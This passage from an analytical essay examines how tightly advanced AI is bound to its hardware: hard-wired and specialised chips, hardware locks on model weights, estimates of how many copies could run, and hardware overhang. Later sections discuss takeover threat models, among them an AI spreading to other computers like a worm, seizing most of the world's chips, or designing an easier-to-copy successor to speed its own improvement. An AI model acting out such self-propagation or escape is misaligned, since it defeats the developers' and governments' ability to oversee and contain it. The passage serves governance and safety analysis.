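where B is a tall, narrow grid and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high, the two contain about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. The chip keeps these numbers in rewritable memory.

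Adapters let a hard-wired model learn something after manufacture, such as a company's vocabulary or a new task, but they can't turn it into a different model. An adapter is an ordinary file that can be copied, and because every HC1 with this model has identical weights, an adapter trained for one card works on all the others. A fleet of robots with hard-wired digital chips could therefore share some of what they learned. This would be much harder for robots whose analog chips had each adapted to their own flaws.

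Replacing the whole model requires new chips. According to The Next Platform, Taalas changes only two metal layers of the chip and can go from a new set of weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, says training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million.

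Larger models have to be spread over many chips. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion. Kharya says that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips", but this looks optimistic. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a one-trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips and Kimi K3 would need 140.

Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second-generation chips in the winter of 2026. The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, and completed the purchase in November. The price could reach $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion that depends on conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD intends to use hard-wired chips alongside its GPUs, but hasn't announced which products will include them or when.

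### The price of a new set of weights

Liu and colleagues estimate that hard-wiring GPT-oss 120B the obvious way, with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight, would cost more than $6 billion in photomasks alone. The model would need over 200 chips. Each chip would hold different weights, so it would need its own set of masks, at about $30 million a set.

Their wiring method reduces the number of chips to 16. It places the weights in four upper metal layers, where the wires are thicker and the masks cheaper, so the 16 chips can share 60 of their roughly 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. The first system would cost an estimated $184 million to develop, and a later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million. For other models, the estimated initial cost ranges from $38 million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

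Liu and colleagues also predict that the 16 chips would generate 249,960 tokens a second while using 6.9 kilowatts. This comes from simulations and a finished chip layout, since nobody has manufactured the chips. They calculate that over three years, a rack of such systems would do more than 12 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of 10,000 H100s, or more than 8 times as much if the owner replaced the weights every year.

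The comparison relies on a surprisingly low speed of 45 tokens a second, which Liu and colleagues measured on one H100 GPU. GPT-oss uses only 4 of the 128 experts in each layer for a given token. These take up about 2 gigabytes, which the H100's memory could deliver more than a thousand times a second. If each H100 generated 570 tokens a second, the hard-wired system would have no cost advantage. It would probably still use less energy, but the case for replacing accelerators with it is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

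### Fixing the architecture but not the weights

A chip can also be specialised for one kind of network without containing any particular model. Etched, an American company, designed a chip called Sohu that can run only transformers, so it can't run many older kinds of network, including those commonly used to recognise images. Etched claims that this specialisation lets Sohu run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 500,000 tokens a second.

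Sohu loads its weights from memory, and it has 144 gigabytes of memory according to NeuronFeed's *What Etched does*. An owner can therefore replace one transformer with another by loading a new file, as on a GPU. Eleven Sohu chips would have enough memory for K3's weights, but they might not be able to run K3, because its architecture is unusual and engineers can't add an operation to a chip's fixed circuits as they can to a program.

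A model designed for Sohu would be type-bound only if it ran too slowly on other kinds of chip. Current transformers run well on accelerators, so a chip like Sohu just adds to the hardware their owners can use.

### Copying in a factory

A hard-wired model has a design file and a weights file. Anyone who has both can copy them in minutes, but making another working unit takes much longer. The table compares making a unit with loading the weights onto a chip.

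| | Accelerator | Fixed-architecture chip | Hard-wired chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model built into the chip | None | The general plan of the network | The plan and the weights |
| Starting another instance | Load the file onto free chips | Load the file onto free chips of this type | Install finished units, or manufacture more |
| Replacing the weights | Load another file | Load another file | Make new masks and chips, in about two months according to Taalas |
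| Making small changes | Load a new file or an adapter | Load a new file, or an adapter if the circuits allow it | Load an adapter |

Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, K3's weights would reach a new set of accelerators in about two minutes. Two months is roughly 40,000 times as long. A factory that already has the masks can make more chips without repeating the design changes, but it still has to process, test and package them.

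The cost of each copy depends heavily on how many the owner wants. If F is the cost of the masks, N the number of copies and u the cost of making one unit, each copy costs

F/N + u

Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks for new GPT-oss weights cost $36.9 million. That comes to $3.69 million per copy for ten copies, $36,900 for a thousand and $369 for a hundred thousand, plus the cost of making the units. An H100, which can hold the same model, costs $30,000 by their estimate. For fewer than about 1,200 copies, the masks alone therefore cost more than buying an H100 for each copy. A business would also consider that one hard-wired system could serve up to 216 requests at once.

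An owner with finished units in a warehouse can start new instances as fast as technicians can install them, but the units have to be ordered in advance and may soon be out of date. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in the weights can load a corrected file onto all its ordinary accelerators the same day. If the chips are hard-wired, it would have to fix the fault with an adapter, if one could correct it, or switch the chips off and wait for new ones.

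The first general AI is unlikely to be hard-wired, because the developer has to finish training the weights before a factory can build them into a chip. Training constantly changes the weights, so it needs hardware that can rewrite them. When training ends, the developer has a file of the weights and a machine that can probably run the model. A hard-wired version would come later, once the developer was confident enough in the model to order thousands of copies.

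There might be an exception if a model had to think for so long that nobody recognised its ability until a faster chip was available. Suppose it needs a billion tokens to solve a hard scientific problem. At 50 tokens a second, this takes almost eight months, but at the HC1's claimed speed it takes about 16 hours. The hard-wired version might then be the first that anyone called a general AI. But the same weights would still run on accelerators, and developers could make the model run faster on them by improving the software or using more chips.

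Liu and colleagues see a partial parallel between their design and Hinton's idea of mortal computation, but the model's knowledge would survive the loss of their hardware. If every hard-wired chip burned, the developer could order more made from the same file, or run the file on GPUs in the meantime. The only permanent losses would be any adapters or working states that nobody had saved elsewhere.

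### Locking a file to approved chips

A developer may also restrict where a model runs, even if it could run on many chips. Training is expensive, and a company that installs its model on customers' devices risks giving competitors a usable copy. Governments may want some models to run only in approved places.

The usual method is to encrypt the weights so that only someone with the right key can read them. An approved chip uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to prove its identity to the developer's server. The server then sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other programs can't read. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten accelerators, of which only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had one.

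Clifford and colleagues wanted cheaper locks that would also work on other chips. One of their methods derives the key from a chip's physical "fingerprint", so nobody has to store the key or send it. They considered three kinds of fingerprint:

- The number of clock cycles that a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. This was the same for Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, which are based on the same chip design, but different for other designs.
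- The rounding errors in a long calculation. These matched between GPUs of the same model, but only if they also ran the same version of the software.
- The contents of a memory circuit when the power comes on. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny manufacturing differences, so the pattern can identify a single chip.

Such a lock can tie a file to one type of hardware or to a single device, depending on which fingerprint the developer chooses. The memory pattern comes from the same kind of device variation that makes analog networks hard to move, but here it only supplies a key, and the weights behind the lock are unchanged.

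Clifford and colleagues tested three ways of scrambling the weights on a small image-recognition network. The network was correct 95.4% of the time with the right fingerprint, the same as before scrambling, and 10% of the time with the wrong one, which is no better than guessing among the ten categories. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds when the network loaded and didn't slow it down afterwards.

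An earlier method, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2020, uses a secret key during training. As Clifford and colleagues describe it, the network learns weights that give correct results only on trusted hardware containing the same key. A developer then has to keep the key as well as the weights, since a backup of the weights would be useless without it.

### Models that work well only on some chips

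Clifford and colleagues also propose what they call soft locks, which don't encrypt anything. Chips differ in which shortcuts they can use to run a model faster. Some can skip weights that are zero, for instance, and some are especially fast with certain number formats. A developer can retrain a model so that it works well in the form that suits approved chips and badly in a form that suits others. The training minimises

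L₁ + λ(ε − L₂)²

where L₁ is the model's error in the approved form, L₂ its error in the other form, ε a high error that the developer wants the other form to have, and λ the importance of reaching it.

In one test, a network that sorted images into 100 categories was right 76% of the time in its approved form. When the researchers removed the quarter of its weights that were closest to zero, its accuracy fell to about 1%. The method failed when they tried to make a network work in one 8-bit number format but not in another. The retrained network's accuracy fell to 47% even in the approved format, and was only 6 points lower in the other.

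A chip without the right circuits can often imitate the missing operation in software. In tests with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, this roughly halved the speed. Such a lock therefore ties the model slightly to one type of chip. The slowdown would matter to a company that pays for thousands of chips, but hardly to someone who wanted to run one copy of a general AI and could wait twice as long for its answers.

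### What a lock can't guarantee

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own. They designed the locks to hinder someone who has obtained the locked file but not the approved hardware, and don't claim to stop anyone with physical access to that hardware. They think soft locks are useful mainly against casual misuse. They recommend combining their methods with established ones such as encryption keys and trusted execution environments.

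Locks can also cause problems for legitimate users. A fingerprint may change slightly as the chip ages, and a manufacturer may revise a chip without changing its name. A software update can change the rounding errors that supply a key, which might stop an approved computer from running its own model. Developers can make a lock tolerate small changes or use separate security hardware instead.

If the only chip that can open a locked file breaks, the developer can recover by locking the original weights to a replacement. It can also approve another type of chip or publish the weights without a lock. A lock therefore limits who can use a model and where, but it doesn't stop anyone who holds the original weights from copying them.

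A locked copy may have learned things since it was made that the original doesn't include. A robot that stores new learning only in encrypted form on its own chip loses that learning if the chip fails, just as it would with an analog chip. The developer can avoid this by having the robot send regular backups. The developer could make a lock permanent by deleting the original weights and every key it holds. The AI would then last only as long as the approved chips, although nothing about how it works requires that.

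## How many copies could run, and how fast could their number grow?

However easy it is to copy an AI's file, the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many suitable chips there are. If A is the number of compatible chips available, k the number that one instance occupies, and c the number of conversations an instance can handle at once, then

instances = A/k, rounded down

conversations = instances × c

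Suppose an AI runs on common accelerators and its owner can use a million of them. If each instance needs eight chips and handles 50 conversations at once, the owner can run 125,000 instances, or 6.25 million conversations. If the AI instead needs a new custom chip and only 10,000 exist, the owner can run 1,250 instances, or 62,500 conversations.

A device-bound AI also has to be taught to each new machine. Suppose the 10,000 chips form 1,250 machines of eight chips each, and teaching one machine takes a month. If only the original can teach, one machine at a time, the last machine will be ready after 104 years. If every machine that has learned then teaches another, the number doubles each month and all 1,250 are ready within 11 months. But the last ones learn through a chain of up to 11 transfers, each of which loses some knowledge.

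The owner could do better by recording the original's outputs and training all the other machines on the recording at the same time. They would be ready in a month, and each would have learned directly from the original. The owner could also use the recording to train machines built after the original has failed.

With this method, teaching delays growth but hardly slows it. If the number of chips doubles every D months and teaching takes T months, the share of chips that have finished learning is 2^(−T/D). The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter currently doubles about every nine months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, 93% of the chips are ready for work at any given time if teaching takes one month, and half are ready if it takes nine.

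### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in "H100-equivalents", by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. The database covers the five largest designers but leaves out smaller makers of specialised chips, such as Groq and Cerebras. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

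By the end of 2025, these designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the total sold to 40–60 million.

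We can use these figures instead of the illustrative million to estimate how many copies of a model like Kimi K3 the world could run. Hyperstack used 32 chips for one instance. If every H100-equivalent were one such chip, 16 million would run 500,000 instances, or 25 million conversations at 50 per instance.

This is only a rough estimate, because H100-equivalents measure speed, whereas the number of chips each instance needs depends mostly on memory. The difference can be large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Jason Li's memory-based estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is that the fast memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open ones.

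Each developer controls only a fraction of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. If OpenAI stopped all its other work, its share could run about 54,000 instances of K3, or 2.7 million conversations.

The leading developers have been increasing their share of the world's computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their capacity couldn't grow much faster than the world's total, which is limited by what factories can produce. The buildout may also slow before then, since it already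 costs nearly $1 trillion a year.

A type-bound AI, one that needs a particular type of chip, may still have many chips to run on. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. If each instance needed 32, that would be enough for about 25,000 instances. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system has only 1,152 chips. A developer could rent TPUs but would have to order hundreds of thousands of Loihi chips.

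### How long a new chip takes

Companies seldom publish full schedules for their chips, so any general figure is approximate. Designing and checking an advanced chip commonly takes one to three years. Manufacturing then takes several months, and packaging and testing take weeks or months more. If design took two years, manufacturing four months, packaging and testing two months, and installation one month, the first chips would start work after 31 months. If sales of ordinary AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, sales would be more than ten times as high by then.

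Much of this time is saved if the design already exists. The remaining steps in this example take seven months, and Taalas claims to need only two months for new weights. Installation has also become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

Making large numbers of a new chip may be harder than making the first. Today's leading accelerators combine advanced processor chips with stacks of fast memory, and joining them requires special packaging. In 2025, the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor chips, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer whose chip needs fast memory would have to outbid them or wait for new factories. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* estimates that a memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes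 several years to start operating. It also cites industry forecasts that shortages will last until at least 2027.

A chip that stores a model's weights next to its computing circuits, as Loihi 2 does, might avoid some of these shortages. It would need far more silicon to run the same model, but an AI company could outbid some of the chip factories' many other customers for production capacity.

Once production begins, it can grow quickly. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter. If a maker could sustain that rate, its output would rise from 10,000 chips a quarter to a million in a little over two years. If its output instead doubled every nine months, as the market as a whole does, the same increase would take five years.

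### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

The best-known estimate of how many copies could run is based on the computing power used to train the AI, not on the world's supply of chips. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.

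Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy at human speed would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computation would then be enough for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. One copy could run for 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky notes that this is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He also expects the copies to earn money to rent more hardware and to find ways of running more copies on the same chips.

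A "copy" here means one worker with its own task, which corresponds to a conversation rather than an instance of the model. The argument also holds only if the owner keeps the computing power, or pays for it, after training ends. A developer that spent its whole budget renting chips for training can't run any copies, but one with twice that budget can run a very large number.

The important assumptions are that running a copy takes far less computation than training, and that the training hardware can also run the finished model. The first assumption broadly holds for language models. A model with P active parameters needs about 2P operations to generate a token. Training on a token takes about 6P operations, because it also involves calculating how to change the weights. The computation needed to train on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model.

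The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so a model like it would generate about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens with the same number of operations. A copy running constantly at 50 tokens a second would generate about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so the computation used for training would run about 1.5 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is about 200 times higher because he assumed a training run 2,000 times as large and copies that each need about ten times as much computation.

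Karnofsky's training run would be enormous by present standards. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 10³⁰ operations would take a year on all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, even at their theoretical top speed. But Karnofsky was thinking of 2036. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a year-long run of the same size would need about 1% of it by the end of 2030.

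The figure of 1.5 million is probably too high for the chips that carry out the final training run, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. Epoch AI assumes that chips generating text reach only 5% to 30% of their top speed. But developers also have many other chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development.

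Other estimates are broadly similar. *Counting AGIs* quotes a calculation that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel at ten words a second. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances, and says this matches the clusters projected for about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading developer will use 6% of its computing capacity to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, mostly on chips specialised for running models. So special hardware can also increase the number of copies, if enough of it exists.

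### What the copies would cost and do

At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for a K3 instance that handles 50 conversations, each conversation costs $1.28 an hour, or about $11,200 a year. Running 1.5 million conversations would cost $17 billion a year, which a company like OpenAI could afford, since its president expects it to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Running 300 million would cost $3.4 trillion a year. But prices are falling by a factor of 13 a year, according to Epoch AI. After two more years at that rate, 300 million conversations of the same quality would cost about $20 billion a year.

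It is harder to estimate how much work gets done in each conversation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 was probably generating each day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens a day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, its daily output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

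Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This covers only tasks GPT-5 could do, so it isn't the number of employees OpenAI could have replaced. Dividing the same computing capacity by 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000. If the first general AI has to think at great length, the number will be much lower than an estimate based on counting conversations, because an AI that needs 100 times as many tokens for each task does a hundredth of the work on the same chips.

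*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, also doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain sectors. These are reasonable doubts about how many copies an owner would want to run, but they don't reduce the number that could run.

A general AI might also learn much more efficiently than a language model. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from today's language models. A person who has learned for 30 years has used 30 years of one brain's computing. If an AI learned in the same way, the computing used to train it could run 30 copies for a year, rather than the 300 million implied by the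 language-model ratio.

Karnofsky's calculation fails for such an AI, but its owner might still be able to run a huge number of copies. If each copy could eventually run on one gaming graphics card, as Byrnes expects, the number of copies would depend on how many cards people already had, rather than on the small computer that trained the first AI. He cites a report that people had already bought 130,000 cards of the type he has in mind.

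### Which AIs can run on their training hardware

Karnofsky's other assumption, that the training hardware can run the copies, depends on how the AI is bound to its hardware.

| Degree of dependence | Copies on the training hardware | What limits further copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on common accelerators | Many, as soon as training ends | The chips that the owner can buy, rent or free from other work |
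| Needs one custom design | Many, if developers trained it on chips of that design | The existing chips of that design, then the factory's output |
| Has its weights fixed at manufacture | Many, from the original file, but more slowly | The hard-wired chips in stock, and accelerators for the rest |
| Has learned the quirks of one device | One | Other suitable devices, and the time to teach each of them |

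A type-bound AI can therefore still fit Karnofsky's argument. A developer that has trained one on 100,000 custom chips can run copies on all of them the next day. But it can't rent another million from cloud companies, so the rapid growth Karnofsky expects after the first year would have to wait until a factory made more chips.

If the AI is device-bound, the calculation no longer applies, no matter how much less computation running takes than training. Suppose a large analog machine trains for a year and produces one general AI in its circuits. The machine can't then run a million copies, because its cells are taken up holding that AI's knowledge. It might handle many conversations at once, but a second independent system would need a second machine.

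### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing capacity to run many copies of a new AI as soon as someone works out how to build it. With the illustrative million accelerators, a developer could go from one instance to 125,000 in the time it takes to distribute a file and free the chips. This 125,000-fold overhang exists because people had already bought the chips for other purposes.

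Byrnes describes an influential argument that discovering the method sooner would be safer, because the stock of chips grows every year and a later discovery would lead to a larger jump. He gives this argument little weight because he thinks the stock is already far larger than a general AI would need. The argument would be stronger if each copy needed thousands of accelerators, because the number of chips sold in the next few years would then matter a great deal.

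Special hardware removes the overhang if the only suitable chips are those the developer made for the first system. If one machine uses them all, the developer starts with one instance and has to build a new machine for each additional one. A device-bound AI has no immediate overhang even if thousands of identical blank machines exist, because each has to be taught first. But if a recorded lesson can teach them in a month, the jump in numbers comes only a month later.

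The overhang is also only delayed if factories can make the special chip in large numbers. The number of copies then rises with production over several years, as in the example of growth from 10,000 chips to a million, instead of jumping in a day. This gives other people more time to respond, though a developer that secretly stockpiled chips could still surprise them. If the special chip is already widely used for something else, such as controlling robots, there is an overhang from the start. A general AI that needed GPUs would have looked badly restricted in 1995, but today it would have millions of chips to run on.

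Engineers could also restore an overhang by redesigning the method for ordinary accelerators, even if it ran much less efficiently on them. Suppose there are S special chips and A ordinary ones, and the redesigned AI needs p times as many chips per instance. It can run more copies than the original if

A/p > S

Let p be the number of ordinary chips needed to replace one special chip. With 10,000 special chips and 16 million ordinary ones, the ordinary chips could run more instances than the special chips for any p below 1,600. If p is 100, an instance needs 800 ordinary chips instead of eight special ones, and the world's ordinary chips could run 20,000 instances, 16 times as many as the special chips. Each instance would be expensive, but a government or a large company might pay for thousands of them.

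A redesign may take a long time. Moving DeepSeek's V4 to another supplier's accelerators took weeks, but its arithmetic stayed much the same. A method that relies on analog physics or irregular connections may run thousands of times more slowly on a GPU, and engineers may not find an equivalent that avoids this slowdown. The general AI could help them look for one. In the illustrative case, the first 1,250 instances could work on 62,500 lines of research at once, and their owner would have a strong reason to assign many of them to this problem. If they succeeded, the number of copies could jump within days, even though the first general AI had needed a rare chip.

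## Which arguments about advanced AI rest on easy copying?

Five common arguments about advanced AI assume that it is easy to copy. They concern an AI that spreads to other people's computers, a rival that steals an AI, an AI that improves itself within days, governments that control AI through chips, and an AI that outlives the machine it runs on. If the AI is type-bound, most of these arguments hold wherever there are enough suitable chips. If it is device-bound, several fail in their usual form, but a weaker version often holds.

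### Spreading to other computers

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a future AI might spread from network to network like a computer worm. They add that one copy of a model needs relatively little computing power, which makes the computers running it extremely difficult to find. Their argument assumes that the AI's file and program are enough to start another instance, and that many suitable computers are outside the developer's control.

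Few computers could run an AI the size of Kimi K3, because it needs at least 16 data-centre chips to run at a useful speed. Whoever pays for those chips may notice that they are busy. An AI that fitted on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, could run on millions of computers.

If the AI needs a rare type of chip, its file could still end up anywhere, but it could run only where those chips are. The chip maker has a list of customers, so if 10,000 chips are spread over 20 data centres, the developer can phone all 20 in an afternoon. This protection against uncontrolled copies weakens as the maker sells more chips, and it disappears if someone adapts the AI to ordinary accelerators.

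A device-bound AI can't leave its machine, but it could still act over a network or try to teach a successor elsewhere. Teaching could take months, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing, because teaching would leave the machine little time for its normal work.

### Stealing the weights

Hackers or a developer's own staff can steal its weights even if it never releases them. Sastry and colleagues note that the thieves may be criminals or hostile states, which regulators can't easily monitor or punish. The argument depends on the stolen weights giving the thief the same system the developer has. This is nearly true for current models, although the thief also needs the right program and enough accelerators. The developer keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft.

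Someone who steals a type-bound AI gets everything it has learned but can't use it properly without the chips. The weights don't decay, so a state could steal them now and obtain the chips later. It could also steal the chip's design, which is a file too, but it would then need a factory able to make the chip. Or it could run the AI very slowly on ordinary accelerators and save it for the most important questions. The theft would still succeed, but later or at greater expense. A hardware lock has a similar effect on someone who steals only the locked file.

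The stored values of a device-bound AI are much less useful to a thief, because they are suited to a chip the thief doesn't have. A thief who also had enough recorded outputs could train a student model to imitate the AI, but the copy would be imperfect. Stealing the whole machine would work, but its owner would notice.

A rival might do better to steal the training method and data and train its own system. That system would have similar abilities, but the rival would have to pay for a full training run. Stealing the weights of an ordinary model saves that expense.

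### Yudkowsky and Cannell on rapid self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that an AI might improve itself faster than anyone could react. As Cannell summarises the idea in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a team creates a human-level AI, which rewrites its own program to get more out of its hardware. The improved version finds further improvements, and within days or even hours the AI far surpasses human ability. Online, people often call this "foom".

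Yudkowsky thinks the brain leaves much room for improvement. In a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he claims that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He also argues that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while a brain can perform only about 100. A skilled designer could therefore build a general intelligence that needs fewer total operations.

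Copying matters here because each new version has to run immediately on existing chips, and because many copies can share the research. Cannell replies that hardware limits the pace, because new GPUs take months or years to arrive and an AI that improves itself within days can use only existing ones. He also assumes that each new level of ability requires a new training run with about ten times as much computation.

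In 2023, Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. He also estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows how long larger training runs would take on a million of these GPUs, and on the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, assuming each ran at the same speed.

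| Size of training run | On 1 million GPUs | On 16 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10²⁶ operations | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 10²⁸ operations | 116 days | 7 days |

If human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations, the next level takes 10²⁷. All the high-end GPUs in Cannell's estimate would together have needed more than a week to do that many, but by the end of 2025 the world's supply could do them in less than a day. OpenAI's own 1.7 million chips could do them in just under a week, so an AI would no longer have to seize most of the world's supply. These times are for chips running at top speed, so the work would take longer in practice. Cannell thought that training spread across the world might waste 90% to 99% of the computing power.

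The growth in chips weakens Cannell's case against a large jump within a week more than it weakens his broader point. If each level takes ten times as much computation as the last, 16 times as many chips let an AI gain only about one extra level in the same time.

This limit matters much less if the AI can find far more efficient methods, since it could then improve without larger training runs. Cannell considers a huge, sudden saving unlikely because, he argues, evolution and human engineers both searched for better methods and arrived at neural networks. One participant in the discussion expected better software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before slower hardware changes became necessary, with a hundredfold improvement taking 6 to 12 months. That is much slower than Yudkowsky's scenario, but it would still give governments and safety researchers very little time to respond.

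### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes also expects a sudden jump, but he doesn't think it requires an AI that improves itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become fully general and that a more brain-like learning method will replace them. He guesses that one gaming card could train such an AI as well as run it, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for training language models in 2022.

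He expects very little research to separate the first impressive version from one far beyond human ability: perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, taking at most about two years. By his account, the AI 2027 forecast puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He explains the difference with a rough formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Forecasters who expect language models to keep improving think that recalcitrance is high but that AIs doing AI research will supply enormous optimisation power. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right method, so a small human team could supply enough optimisation power. He argues that the critical jump will already have happened by the time an AI is very good at AI research.

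Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People have learned to farm, do science and build rockets with a single brain design, compact enough for the genome to specify. This shows that a general learning method exists, but not that people will find it soon or that it will fit on one graphics card. Byrnes says he does not defend his claim about language models in the essay, and he expects events to settle it fairly soon.

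His scenario would look quite different if the brain-like method needed brain-like chips. The discovery would not turn the world's gaming cards into potential general AIs overnight. An AI tied to one type of chip could still load better software onto every chip of that type immediately, but any improvement that required a new chip would have to wait for a factory to make it.

A device-bound AI would also lack a convenient way to experiment on itself. A commenter under Cannell's essay points out that a digital AI could copy parts of its own program and compare versions as they run. A device-bound AI would have to experiment without a saved version to return to, or train another machine for each trial.

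Byrnes lists several ways an AI could surpass people. A device-bound AI could still have more neurons, greater speed and better motivation, but developers couldn't clone it and merge what the clones had learned. Byrnes also expects training from scratch to take only a couple of weeks, partly because developers would run it in parallel. But they couldn't easily split device-bound training across many chips.

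But a device-bound AI that is good at research could design a different AI for ordinary accelerators instead of improving itself, and that successor could then improve as quickly as any other software. Device-binding would slow the first step of a rapid takeoff but might not affect the later ones.

### Controlling AI through chips

The case for governing AI through chips starts from the fact that models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Large clusters are also easy to detect because they use a lot of power, and officials can measure their computing capacity. Few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML produces.

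Governments could therefore keep an international register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or make such runs impossible without the consent of several parties. Manufacturers could also physically limit how many chips a customer can connect.

A type-bound AI would make such control easier, as Byrnes argued in *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*, a forum thread that Kokotajlo and Nabeshima started in January 2021. If a general AI needed a strange new chip to run at a reasonable cost, he wrote, it would be "less far-fetched" for governments to control who ran it, though still "pretty far-fetched". He thought this might last a couple of years, until others reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered the chip.

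Reproducing a digital chip could plausibly take a couple of years, since designing and manufacturing one takes roughly that long. An analog chip made with an unfamiliar process might take longer.

Unusual chips could also escape rules written for ordinary ones. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Neuromorphic chips work with spikes, so this measure may not fit them. The paper's main example is IBM's NorthPole chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 672 watts and produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100.

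This example is weaker than it looks because the H100 handled one request at a time, while the NorthPole system handled 28. More importantly, the EU threshold counts the operations used in training, and NorthPole was only running a finished model. The concern is more serious for an AI that learns on neuromorphic chips, because officials may have no agreed way to measure how much computation its training took.

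Kashif and colleagues also warn that such systems are "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect", since their weights keep changing as they work. They suggest that each chip should report a weight-change ratio:

WTR = number of weights changed in a given period / total number of weights

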